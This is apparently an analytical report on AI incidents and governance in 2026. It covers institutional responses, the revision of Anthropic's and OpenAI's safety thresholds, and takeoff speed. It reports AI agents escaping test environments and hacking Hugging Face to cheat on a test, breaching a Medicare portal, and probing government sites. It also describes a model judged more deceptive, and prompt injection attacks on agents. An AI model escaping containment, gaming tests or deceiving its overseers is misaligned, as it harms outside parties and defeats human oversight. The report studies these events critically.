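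The six advances are also famous, and an advance usually becomes famous because people reacted to it. In Epoch AI's data, 18 models set a new overall record between March 2023 and August 2026, and only two of them, GPT-4 and GPT-5, are among the six. Few of the other 16 prompted a government measure that mentioned them. Most people have never heard of o1-mini, which raised the record more than any other model on the list after GPT-4.

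## Was it the capability or the visible incident that moved institutions?

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. AI's hacking ability was also rising steeply, so institutions could have been reacting to the capability or to the incidents. Both mattered. Findings about capability mostly led to limits on who could use a model, and some of those limits came before the first big disclosure. Incidents mostly led companies to change how they trained and monitored their models. Neither had led Congress to pass a law on the most advanced AI by 4 December.

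### When incidents happened and when people heard of them

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported an unusually automated cyberattack. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in what it called a "highly isolated environment". *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models got out and broke into Hugging Face to find material to help them cheat on the test. The immediate harm was limited, but many observers called the attack a warning shot.

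The incident was less of a surprise inside OpenAI. An employee told Booth that related incidents "have been happening for a while" and that the company always tried to patch the gaps. Anthropic had disclosed in April that a copy of Mythos had gained access it wasn't supposed to have. The company found out when the model emailed a researcher.

The breach of an Australian government website took much longer to come to light. OpenAI had assigned an agent to find figures on Australia's spending on medicines, and on 18 June the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The government has found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and notified the government 30 days later, on 10 September. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*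 (Stone, 2026) adds that the company sent its warning to a general public inbox, although it had staff in Australia and a lobbying firm that knew how to reach ministers' offices.

The Australian government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened, and only then could it begin to respond. If AI's hacking ability doubles every four months, it grew by about 60% in that time. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first 54 days, when OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, and not the other 30, when OpenAI knew but the Australian government didn't. OpenAI had known about the breach for a week when it announced stronger safeguards on 18 August.

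The public heard about the incidents out of order. The Medicare breach happened a month before OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face but became public two months after it. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Reports of incidents multiplied through the autumn largely because companies had started searching their records. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 test runs, and it found three incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs, in which its models had hacked outside organisations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

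### The reasons institutions gave

The table lists the main responses in order, with the reasons that the institutions themselves gave.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Reason given | What else was going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | The US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 for about two weeks | Capability | Someone claimed to have got round Mythos's safeguards |
| Late July | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | Both | Lawmakers and researchers were calling for tighter controls |
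| Summer | Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act | Both | More companies were disclosing incidents |
| 7 August | OpenAI slowed the release of a new model, Astra | Capability | OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack 17 days earlier |
| Late September | OpenAI paused training again | An incident | OpenAI had just disclosed unexpected behaviour on US government websites |
| 4 October | President Trump announced a federal AI task force | American leadership in AI | AI companies had signed a voluntary accord the week before |
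| Mid-October | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Possible breaches of consumer protection law | An election was three weeks away |

The first row shows that the government acted without needing a rogue agent to prompt it. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that the government cited cybersecurity concerns when it forced Anthropic to suspend Fable, and allowed the model back after reaching an agreement with the company. The president's order on vetting new models also came in June. But the government wasn't responding to capability alone when it suspended Fable, because the claim that Mythos's safeguards had failed seems to have triggered the suspension.

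OpenAI's reasons in August are harder to separate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face, early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's safety policy, and rapid progress in its internal research. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

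The dates suggest that the incident mattered more than this implies. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research jobs where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The two-week pause in training began in late July, before OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might be at the critical level, although its staff may have seen signs of this earlier. According to a New York Times report that Stone cites, employees had warned months before the attack that the company was not monitoring its tests well enough, and the company had ignored them. OpenAI changed its monitoring only in response to the attack.

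Some of OpenAI's measures can be traced to either the attack or the finding about Astra. After the attack, OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, used tools in training or evaluation. The finding about Astra led to a stricter rule, which required monitoring all of that model's tool use. OpenAI also paused some work on Astra, which had taken no part in the attack. Its safety policy had committed it to pausing development at the critical level, so it might have done this even without the attack on Hugging Face. By September, both capability and the attack were again behind OpenAI's caution. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company was being especially cautious with a more capable model because of the incident.

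OpenAI also had a commercial reason to emphasise capability, because a model too dangerous to release sounds like a powerful product, while a break-in suggests poor security. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made a similar point about the company's July disclosure in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), arguing that investors hear OpenAI's stories about dangerous models as stories about powerful ones. But the measures that followed used too many resources to be only publicity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model took about 20% as much computing power as running it.

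Political pressure may also have contributed. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) asks how much Senator Bernie Sanders influenced OpenAI's decision, since he had threatened Senate action just over a week before the announcement. The threat came too late to have caused the July pause, but it could have influenced what OpenAI announced in August.

The second pause is the clearest response to an incident. On 20 September, an agent under test reached the internet without permission, despite the new safeguards. OpenAI said this had exposed a gap in its controls, and it stopped running its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and retested the system (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The company did not cite any new capability. However, it made the decision only hours after disclosing that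 its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), so it may also have been responding to the bad publicity.

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited both capability and a visible incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their models. Lieu's announcement, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *AI #179 Part 2*, said that a model escaped its guardrails in the Hugging Face attack and that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had inadequate guardrails.

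Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, can't have begun as a response to the attack. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) already described it on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's disclosure. Zvi describes the bill as essentially a federal version of existing state laws, and its sponsors had probably written most of it before they knew about the attack. After meeting lawmakers, Sam Altman told reporters that Hugging Face had "not really" come up, though he had little reason to draw attention to it.

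Campaigners also cited resignations and leaks. On 16 September a coalition of groups urged the Senate to pass binding safety standards. In a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)), the coalition said that the summer's incidents and several whistleblower accounts together required a strong response. Earlier that month the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction.

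When President Trump announced the task force, he said it would keep America in the lead, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). He did not mention any incident. Incidents were clearly part of the FTC's inquiry, although the agency used its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC had begun investigating in the summer and wanted documents about the incidents.

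### Can the two causes be separated?

An incident also demonstrates capability. A weaker model could not have broken into Hugging Face, and officials who had ignored a rising test score may have understood what the score meant once a company had been hacked. If so, capability still caused their response, through the incident.

But whether an incident happens also depends on how well a company contains and monitors its models. Experts blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), and the developers had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards for the tests. A more careful company with equally capable models might have had no incident to disclose.

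The number of known incidents can rise without any change in capability. Suppose a company runs 100,000 tests a month, a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000, and staff notice a tenth of those cases. They'll know about one incident a month. If more capable models misbehave twice as often, staff will know about two. If staff instead start checking every test, they'll know about ten, even though the models haven't changed.

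Timing is weak evidence as well, because disclosures were frequent. If OpenAI had published its 19 cases on random days between 21 July and 16 October, an unrelated government decision in that period would have had about an 80% chance of falling within a week after one of them. If it had published them in six batches, the chance would still have been about 40%.

The most useful comparison is between incidents at OpenAI. Its models had escaped from test environments before July, and the company patched the gaps or shut down the system involved. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused training over safety for the first time. The earlier escapes had drawn little outside attention, which suggests that visibility was a cause of the stronger response. Severity is the main alternative explanation, since Altman has called the Hugging Face attack the most severe incident so far.

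### More proposals than laws

Congress reacted mostly by writing bills. By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens on AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those 11 had reached the House floor. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. A month later, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described a bipartisan Senate bill from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar as a long way from a deal.

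None of the three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI had become law by 4 December. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release one, which is mainly a response to capability. The draft SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed others, which fits the summer's incidents more closely.

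The November election may explain the timing of these proposals better than the incidents do. Hashim and Irwin explain that many Democrats put forward AI plans in the weeks before the vote because they expected to win control of Congress and wanted to shape what came next. Democrats then won both houses. A bill that hasn't passed lapses when a new Congress meets in January, so a bill published in December is largely a way to stake out a position for the following year.

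California and New York had already passed laws requiring large AI developers to report incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI therefore had no duty under these laws to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. The version that New York's legislature originally passed would have required disclosure, according to the bill's sponsor, who blames industry lobbying for the change. Lawmakers had acted before a major incident, but they set the threshold too high to cover most incidents that could serve as warnings.

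President Trump's statements were mixed. After the July disclosures he said "We're looking at controls", according to the news site CTech. In late September he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

His administration did more than the last two statements suggest. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. The task force also gave developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. That deadline is 163 days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, while legislation can take years. But agreements and orders are easier to reverse than laws, as Trump showed when he revoked his predecessor's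 order on AI.

Companies changed more in the short term, though the changes were limited. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August, and both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some releases or gave selected partners access first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that "neither is stopping".

### Did repeated incidents wear attention down?

The limited record from July to early December suggests that people became more worried with each AI incident, rather than getting used to them as NASA got used to damaged seals.

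OpenAI's two pauses offer the most direct comparison. The first followed an attack on Hugging Face in which hundreds of agents took part. The second followed a September incident that did far less damage, in which an agent sent queries to a public chatbot. The second pause was still at least as broad as the first, and temporarily covered all use of OpenAI's most capable models. If OpenAI had been getting used to such events, it should have responded less strongly the second time.

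OpenAI also noticed the September incident much sooner. Its monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the training, according to *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026). Under the August rules, staff who received the most serious kind of alert had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were supposed to pause the activity. If this alert was of that kind, detection had improved more than the response.

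Lawmakers' proposals also became stronger. According to Zvi, the first version of the FRONTIER Act would have permanently overridden state laws, whereas none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. In mid-October, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the opportunity for AI policy "feels wide open". In its letter to the Senate, the coalition treated the incidents as a series that together justified action. DeLeo and colleagues say that events often lead to new policy in this way.

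These sources aren't typical of the public, however. Campaigners and journalists who specialise in AI would probably be among the last to tire of AI incidents. Monthly polls that repeated the same question, or counts of news stories about incidents of similar severity, would be much better evidence. Attention also had other causes. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge in public attention to AI risk in September, after Coxon's resignation, and by then the election campaign was under way.

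The public had also seen only a small share of the incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes by late September, according to an Axios report that Parekh summarises. These included both deliberate attempts to make models misbehave and real-world events, and many remained unpublished. If 10,000 of them were OpenAI's, the 19 cases it had published by mid-October would be about one in 500. Most of the rest may be trivial, but we can't tell from the public's reaction to 19 cases how it would react to thousands.

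Fatigue may be more likely among the people who review the episodes. As with the blue dots, their idea of a serious incident could narrow as incidents become common. Staff could also compare later break-ins with the one at Hugging Face and dismiss any that did less damage.

Less than five months had passed since OpenAI's first disclosure, which is little time for such habits to form. NASA was still alert almost three years after it lost Challenger, but no longer was by the time it lost Columbia. OpenAI has said it expects to pause training again as AI develops. Regular pauses could mean the company is taking each warning seriously, or they could become a routine that staff complete without fixing the underlying problem. Outsiders could tell the difference by checking whether the same kinds of escape keep happening after training resumes.

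## Do AI companies' safety thresholds hold when capabilities rise step by step?

The largest AI companies have tried to guard against such routines by deciding in advance which abilities call for stronger safeguards. A company sets a level of ability, called a capability threshold, and promises to test for it and to have certain safeguards ready when a model reaches it. A fixed threshold should catch a slow rise as well as a fast one. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed record of its thresholds. It rewrote the one for AI research several times as its models approached it, and it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Yet in November 2026 it announced that it had met the rewritten threshold, without waiting for a model that clearly passed it.

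### What the companies promise

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 lists four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to carry out serious sabotage, and one concerns automating research. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks.

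Anthropic's research threshold can be met by either a level of AI ability or a rate of progress. It is met if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier pace, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, more computing power and better algorithms together normally make a ninefold difference. Because the gains multiply, twice the rate would make an 81-fold difference in the same time.

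OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, has two levels. OpenAI won't release a model at the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and at the "Critical" level it requires safeguards during development too. For AI that improves AI, the Critical level also includes a rate of progress, which OpenAI would reach by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

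The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* adds an alert below each critical level. The company intends the alert to sound early enough that a model can't reach the critical level before the next round of tests. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached a critical level. For models that reach a critical level in AI research, it also requires one before large-scale use inside the company.

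A trigger based on the rate of progress can miss a steady rise in capabilities, just as a steady rise may never set off an alarm with a moving baseline. Under Anthropic's July revision, the company does not cross the rate-based half of the threshold if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. A steady rise can therefore trigger only the half based on ability.

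The thresholds also leave out some dangers. None of Anthropic's four covers hacking, so none of them led to its best-known act of restraint, withholding Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi calls it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threats, but grants the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough on their own to be included.

### One threshold over three years

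The research threshold shows how a limit can change while models approach it.

| Date | What Anthropic's policy said | Where its models stood |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | An AI that could copy itself and keep itself running would trigger stricter safeguards | Mostly chatbots |
| October 2024 | That ability would only prompt more tests; a new threshold covered AI that significantly advances AI development | Below the new threshold |
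| March 2025 | Two thresholds: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically speeding up progress | Below both |
| 10 February 2026 | No change | Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.6 below the entry-level threshold, but found this increasingly hard to show |
| 24 February 2026 | Dramatic acceleration, such as two years of 2018–2024 progress in one | Below the threshold |
| 2 April 2026 | Doubling refers to AI progress, not to researchers' productivity | Below the threshold |
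| 8 July 2026 | Progress must also seem likely to accelerate further | A week later, close to the threshold |
| 10 November 2026 | No change | Anthropic expected future models to meet it |

Anthropic began by loosening its testing rules. Its 2023 policy called for new tests after every three months of improvements to a model, and for a safety margin between the tested level of capability and the dangerous one. Anthropic reviewed its compliance a year later and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It also admitted that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that it couldn't measure the safety margin in one field. The new policy extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin.

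Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, which is plausible. But a longer interval gives capabilities more time to grow between tests. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 131 days, that length grows 1.6-fold in three months and 2.6-fold in six.

Judgement then replaced much of the testing. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it said that ruling out the entry-level research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which its policy required only for models above the threshold. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy, and the current version no longer includes that threshold. The change loosened the policy less than it appears to, because the old threshold required Anthropic to explain how it dealt with misaligned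 models, and Anthropic now reports on that risk under the sabotage threshold.

METR (2026), an outside reviewer, found Anthropic's new reasoning weak. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, relying partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

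By August 2026, Anthropic's models were scoring too high for its best task-based tests to measure them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report. Anthropic instead assessed the pace of its own progress, which it reported had risen by "less than a factor of 2".

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), which compares Anthropic's public statements, gives METR's calculation from the private version of the report as 1.97, close to the threshold. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold difference instead of an 81-fold one. METR's later estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3, which was far too wide to distinguish the two.

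People who knew the evidence well disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had by mid-July, though METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not crossed". Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, judged from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

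The comparison rate can rise because the policy measures progress against the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. The company was fairly confident that its speed-up in 2025 came from people, more computing power or other factors. Suppose progress had long run at 10 points a year and then rose to 14 for several generations of models. Doubling would mean reaching 20 points a year if Anthropic attributed the rise to AI, but 28 if it attributed the rise to human researchers. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to check which explanation is right.

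Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. On 26 October it warned them that it might not recognise an acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. On 9 November, in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, it said that this model did not meet the threshold on its own, although the assessment was uncertain. The next day it finally said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build.

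Anthropic could make this decision early because the policy uses the word "expect". Test results lag behind the research that produces them, so a company that waits for proof of acceleration will act late. But Zinner found no announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and the filing didn't identify the future models the company had in mind. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

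### When a company can't rule out a danger

A company can act on an ambiguous test result. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and tighter security to stop thieves from copying the model. Anthropic hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to need the safeguards, but it couldn't rule this out.

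Anthropic (2026) later called this position a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't prove that the risk was high, since knowing biology is not the same as being able to make a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Fast progress therefore delays the response even at the testing stage.

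Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger would fail, whereas Anthropic treated doubt as a reason to act. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it slowed Astra's release because it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability. Two weeks before that decision, Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network asking how an earlier model could break into another company without counting as Critical. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of software flaw. OpenAI kept the earlier model at High. The written threshold left room for a large disagreement over whether a real attack met it.

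Eight days before the May 2025 launch, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required the company to protect the model against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal it. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that few employees could manage such a theft. This may well be right, but the company reached that conclusion just before the stricter standard would have applied.

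The filters also worked less well than the company believed, which shows that a company can formally keep to a safety threshold while the safeguard behind it fails. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters that it hadn't noticed earlier, and revised its assessment of the past risk.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, said that its safety levels implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. The February 2026 rewrite removed that unconditional promise.

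Anthropic now promises to delay development and release in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained that risk. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

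These promises don't cover a close race against at least one careless company, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in situations they don't cover, but it doesn't promise to.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. It also said that governments had done little, and that ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade them to do more. Some of the safeguards planned for more capable models, it said, were beyond any one company, and it cited a report from the research organisation RAND that judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". An executive quoted by Semafor said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are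 blazing ahead".

Critics replied that a commitment means little if a company drops it when it becomes hard to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some had stopped believing any AI company's safety commitments. GovAI, an AI governance research group, gave a more mixed assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It credited the company with honesty about what it could achieve alone, but saw a risk that others would weaken their own policies in turn.

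OpenAI had already tied its limits to its rivals' behaviour. Fortune (2025) reported that under the April 2025 revision the company might release a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. It had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". A limit that depends on competitors can shift even if its wording never changes. Each company can release a slightly riskier model because another has, and over time all of them can end up accepting far more risk than they did at first without breaking their own rules.

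Anthropic's reasons for the change are closer to the competitive pressures that Rasmussen described than to normalisation of deviance. Unlike NASA, Anthropic didn't justify the change by pointing to its safe record.

### A weakness that companies have learned to live with

The security researcher Johann Rehberger sees a closer parallel to NASA in how companies build AI agents. An agent that reads emails or web pages can mistake an attacker's text for its user's instructions. A hidden line in a web page, for example, might tell it to send private files to a stranger. This attack, called prompt injection, has been publicly known since 2022, and developers have no reliable way to prevent it.

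In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), Rehberger argues that companies keep giving agents more access to files, accounts and software. Each time an agent runs without a disaster, people trust it a little more and remove another check, mistaking the absence of a successful attack for evidence of security. Rehberger takes the term "normalization of deviance" from Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster, and points out that some companies must know about the danger because they warn about it in their own product documents.

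A safe record is weaker evidence than it seems at this scale. If 10,000 sessions with an agent pass without a serious attack, a company can be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 3 in 10,000. At a million sessions a day, that would still allow up to 300 serious attacks daily. Future sessions may also be more dangerous than past ones, because attackers can study a product and wait until it has access to something worth stealing.

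A company could answer that it has weighed the danger and that useful agents are worth some risk, just as people accept some credit card fraud. That answer would be stronger if the company had said beforehand how much harm it would tolerate. Rehberger's argument also concerns everyday product decisions, which mostly don't involve the catastrophic risks that the formal thresholds cover. A company could hold to its threshold for biological weapons while its standards for agents slipped.

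### Models that companies held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

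OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 is the best evidence against the view that small capability gains always get released. The name suggests a minor update, which a company used to gradual change might release without much scrutiny. OpenAI compared the model with a standard and held it back, even though that meant missing a launch. However, the threshold wasn't the only reason to do so, because the decision came during a month of bad publicity about rogue agents and customers may not want a model that deceives them.

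OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, the previous release, on most of the company's alignment tests. Because the baseline changes with each release, this comparison doesn't show whether either model would have met the standard OpenAI applied a year earlier.

On 30 November, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Twenty days earlier, it had told investors that it had met its research threshold. The pause went beyond the steps that the company's policy plans for that threshold, which don't include a halt to general releases.

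But the threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and that research happens inside the company. Pausing public releases does not by itself stop a company from training models or using them to build better ones. Anthropic seems to recognise this gap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October plans include a policy framework on the speed of research, because rules about releasing dangerous models may not be enough.

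### Telling drift from learning

A company that never revised its thresholds would be making a mistake. Anthropic wrote its 2023 policy when language models were mostly chatbots, so it had to guess which abilities would matter. In 2024 it decided that an AI able to copy itself didn't yet need stricter safeguards, possibly because it understood the danger better by then. Revising thresholds just as models approach them is also weak evidence of bad faith. People tend to discover that a rule is ambiguous when they have to apply it, so even an honest company would make many changes at that point.

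Since 2024 Anthropic has mostly loosened the rules about what it must do and tightened the rules about what it must disclose. It has lengthened the interval between tests, dropped insiders from the threats its security standard covers, narrowed the research threshold and made its promise to pause conditional. But it now publishes regular risk reports, says when it has redacted something, and lets an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, demand an outside review. Both trends have exceptions. Anthropic added a threshold for biological weapons in 2025, and in 2026 it reduced the number of employees who must receive the full risk reports.

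If better understanding were the only cause, some discoveries should have shown that the old rules were too lax and led to stricter duties to act. The lopsided pattern suggests that competition and cost also played a part, and Anthropic says they did in the case of the pause. The company deserves some credit for making that change openly. As it points out, it could have kept the promise but defined the future safeguards so weakly that it could always meet them, and outsiders would have found that harder to spot.

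A company's reasons for revising a limit also matter. A study showing that a feared ability does little to help an attacker is a reason to raise the limit. The fact that the last model exceeded the limit without incident is a much weaker reason, and a competitor's release is not evidence of how dangerous the ability is. A company could make its reasons more credible by applying each revised limit only to models it hasn't yet tested, so that nobody can adjust it to fit a known result.

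The most direct check is to apply the original standard to the newest model. If a company loosens a limit by 20% at each of five revisions, the final limit is about two and a half times the first, but comparing each version only with the previous one shows a change of just 20%. Anthropic keeps its old policies online, which makes the longer comparison possible. A reviewer could ask whether Mythos 5.2 can fully automate entry-level AI research, which was a threshold in Anthropic's policy until February 2026. If it can, the company would have to explain why passing that level no longer matters.

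Outsiders are better placed to ask such questions than staff who have worked through every revision, but they depend on the company for access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, although it removed nothing. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* found that the safety document for GPT-5.5 listed no outside evaluators for the self-improvement threshold, though several had tested the model's biological and hacking abilities. Anthropic's policy also provides for a yearly outside audit, but the auditors check whether the company followed its current procedures, not whether they are weaker than the ones they replaced.

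## Is a slower takeoff safer?

Many people hope that the takeoff from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it will be slow, because testing a model, arguing over the result and adding safeguards all take time. A slow takeoff would probably be safer if weaker AI systems reveal the faults of stronger ones and progress comes in steps that people notice. Without such steps, institutions might waste most of the extra time. Speed is partly a choice, but the slowdowns AI companies have offered so far would add only weeks or months.

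### What counts as slow

The usual definitions come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). As AI Impacts lists them, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Governments could negotiate a treaty during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they could use only what they had prepared beforehand.

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, gives Bostrom's equation for the speed:

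rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much effort each improvement takes. If AI tripled the total effort while each improvement came to need twice as much, progress would be one and a half times as fast. Takeoff therefore speeds up as long as AI adds effort faster than the remaining problems get harder.

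In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth the world economy has ever had, and Bostrom would probably class it as moderate.

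*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast of this kind by the researcher Tom Davidson. He expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. The review compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though every point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away.

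Economic output may also be the wrong thing to measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, has said he expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. In that case, neither of Christiano's doublings would happen.

### Do weaker systems show the same faults?

The case for a slow takeoff has three premises: weaker AI systems show much the same faults as later ones but do less damage; people notice those faults and see the danger in them; and institutions then have time to fix the problem and use that time. OpenAI appealed to the need for time when it argued for a gradual transition to AGI. After the attack on Hugging Face, Sam Altman said that AI development might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

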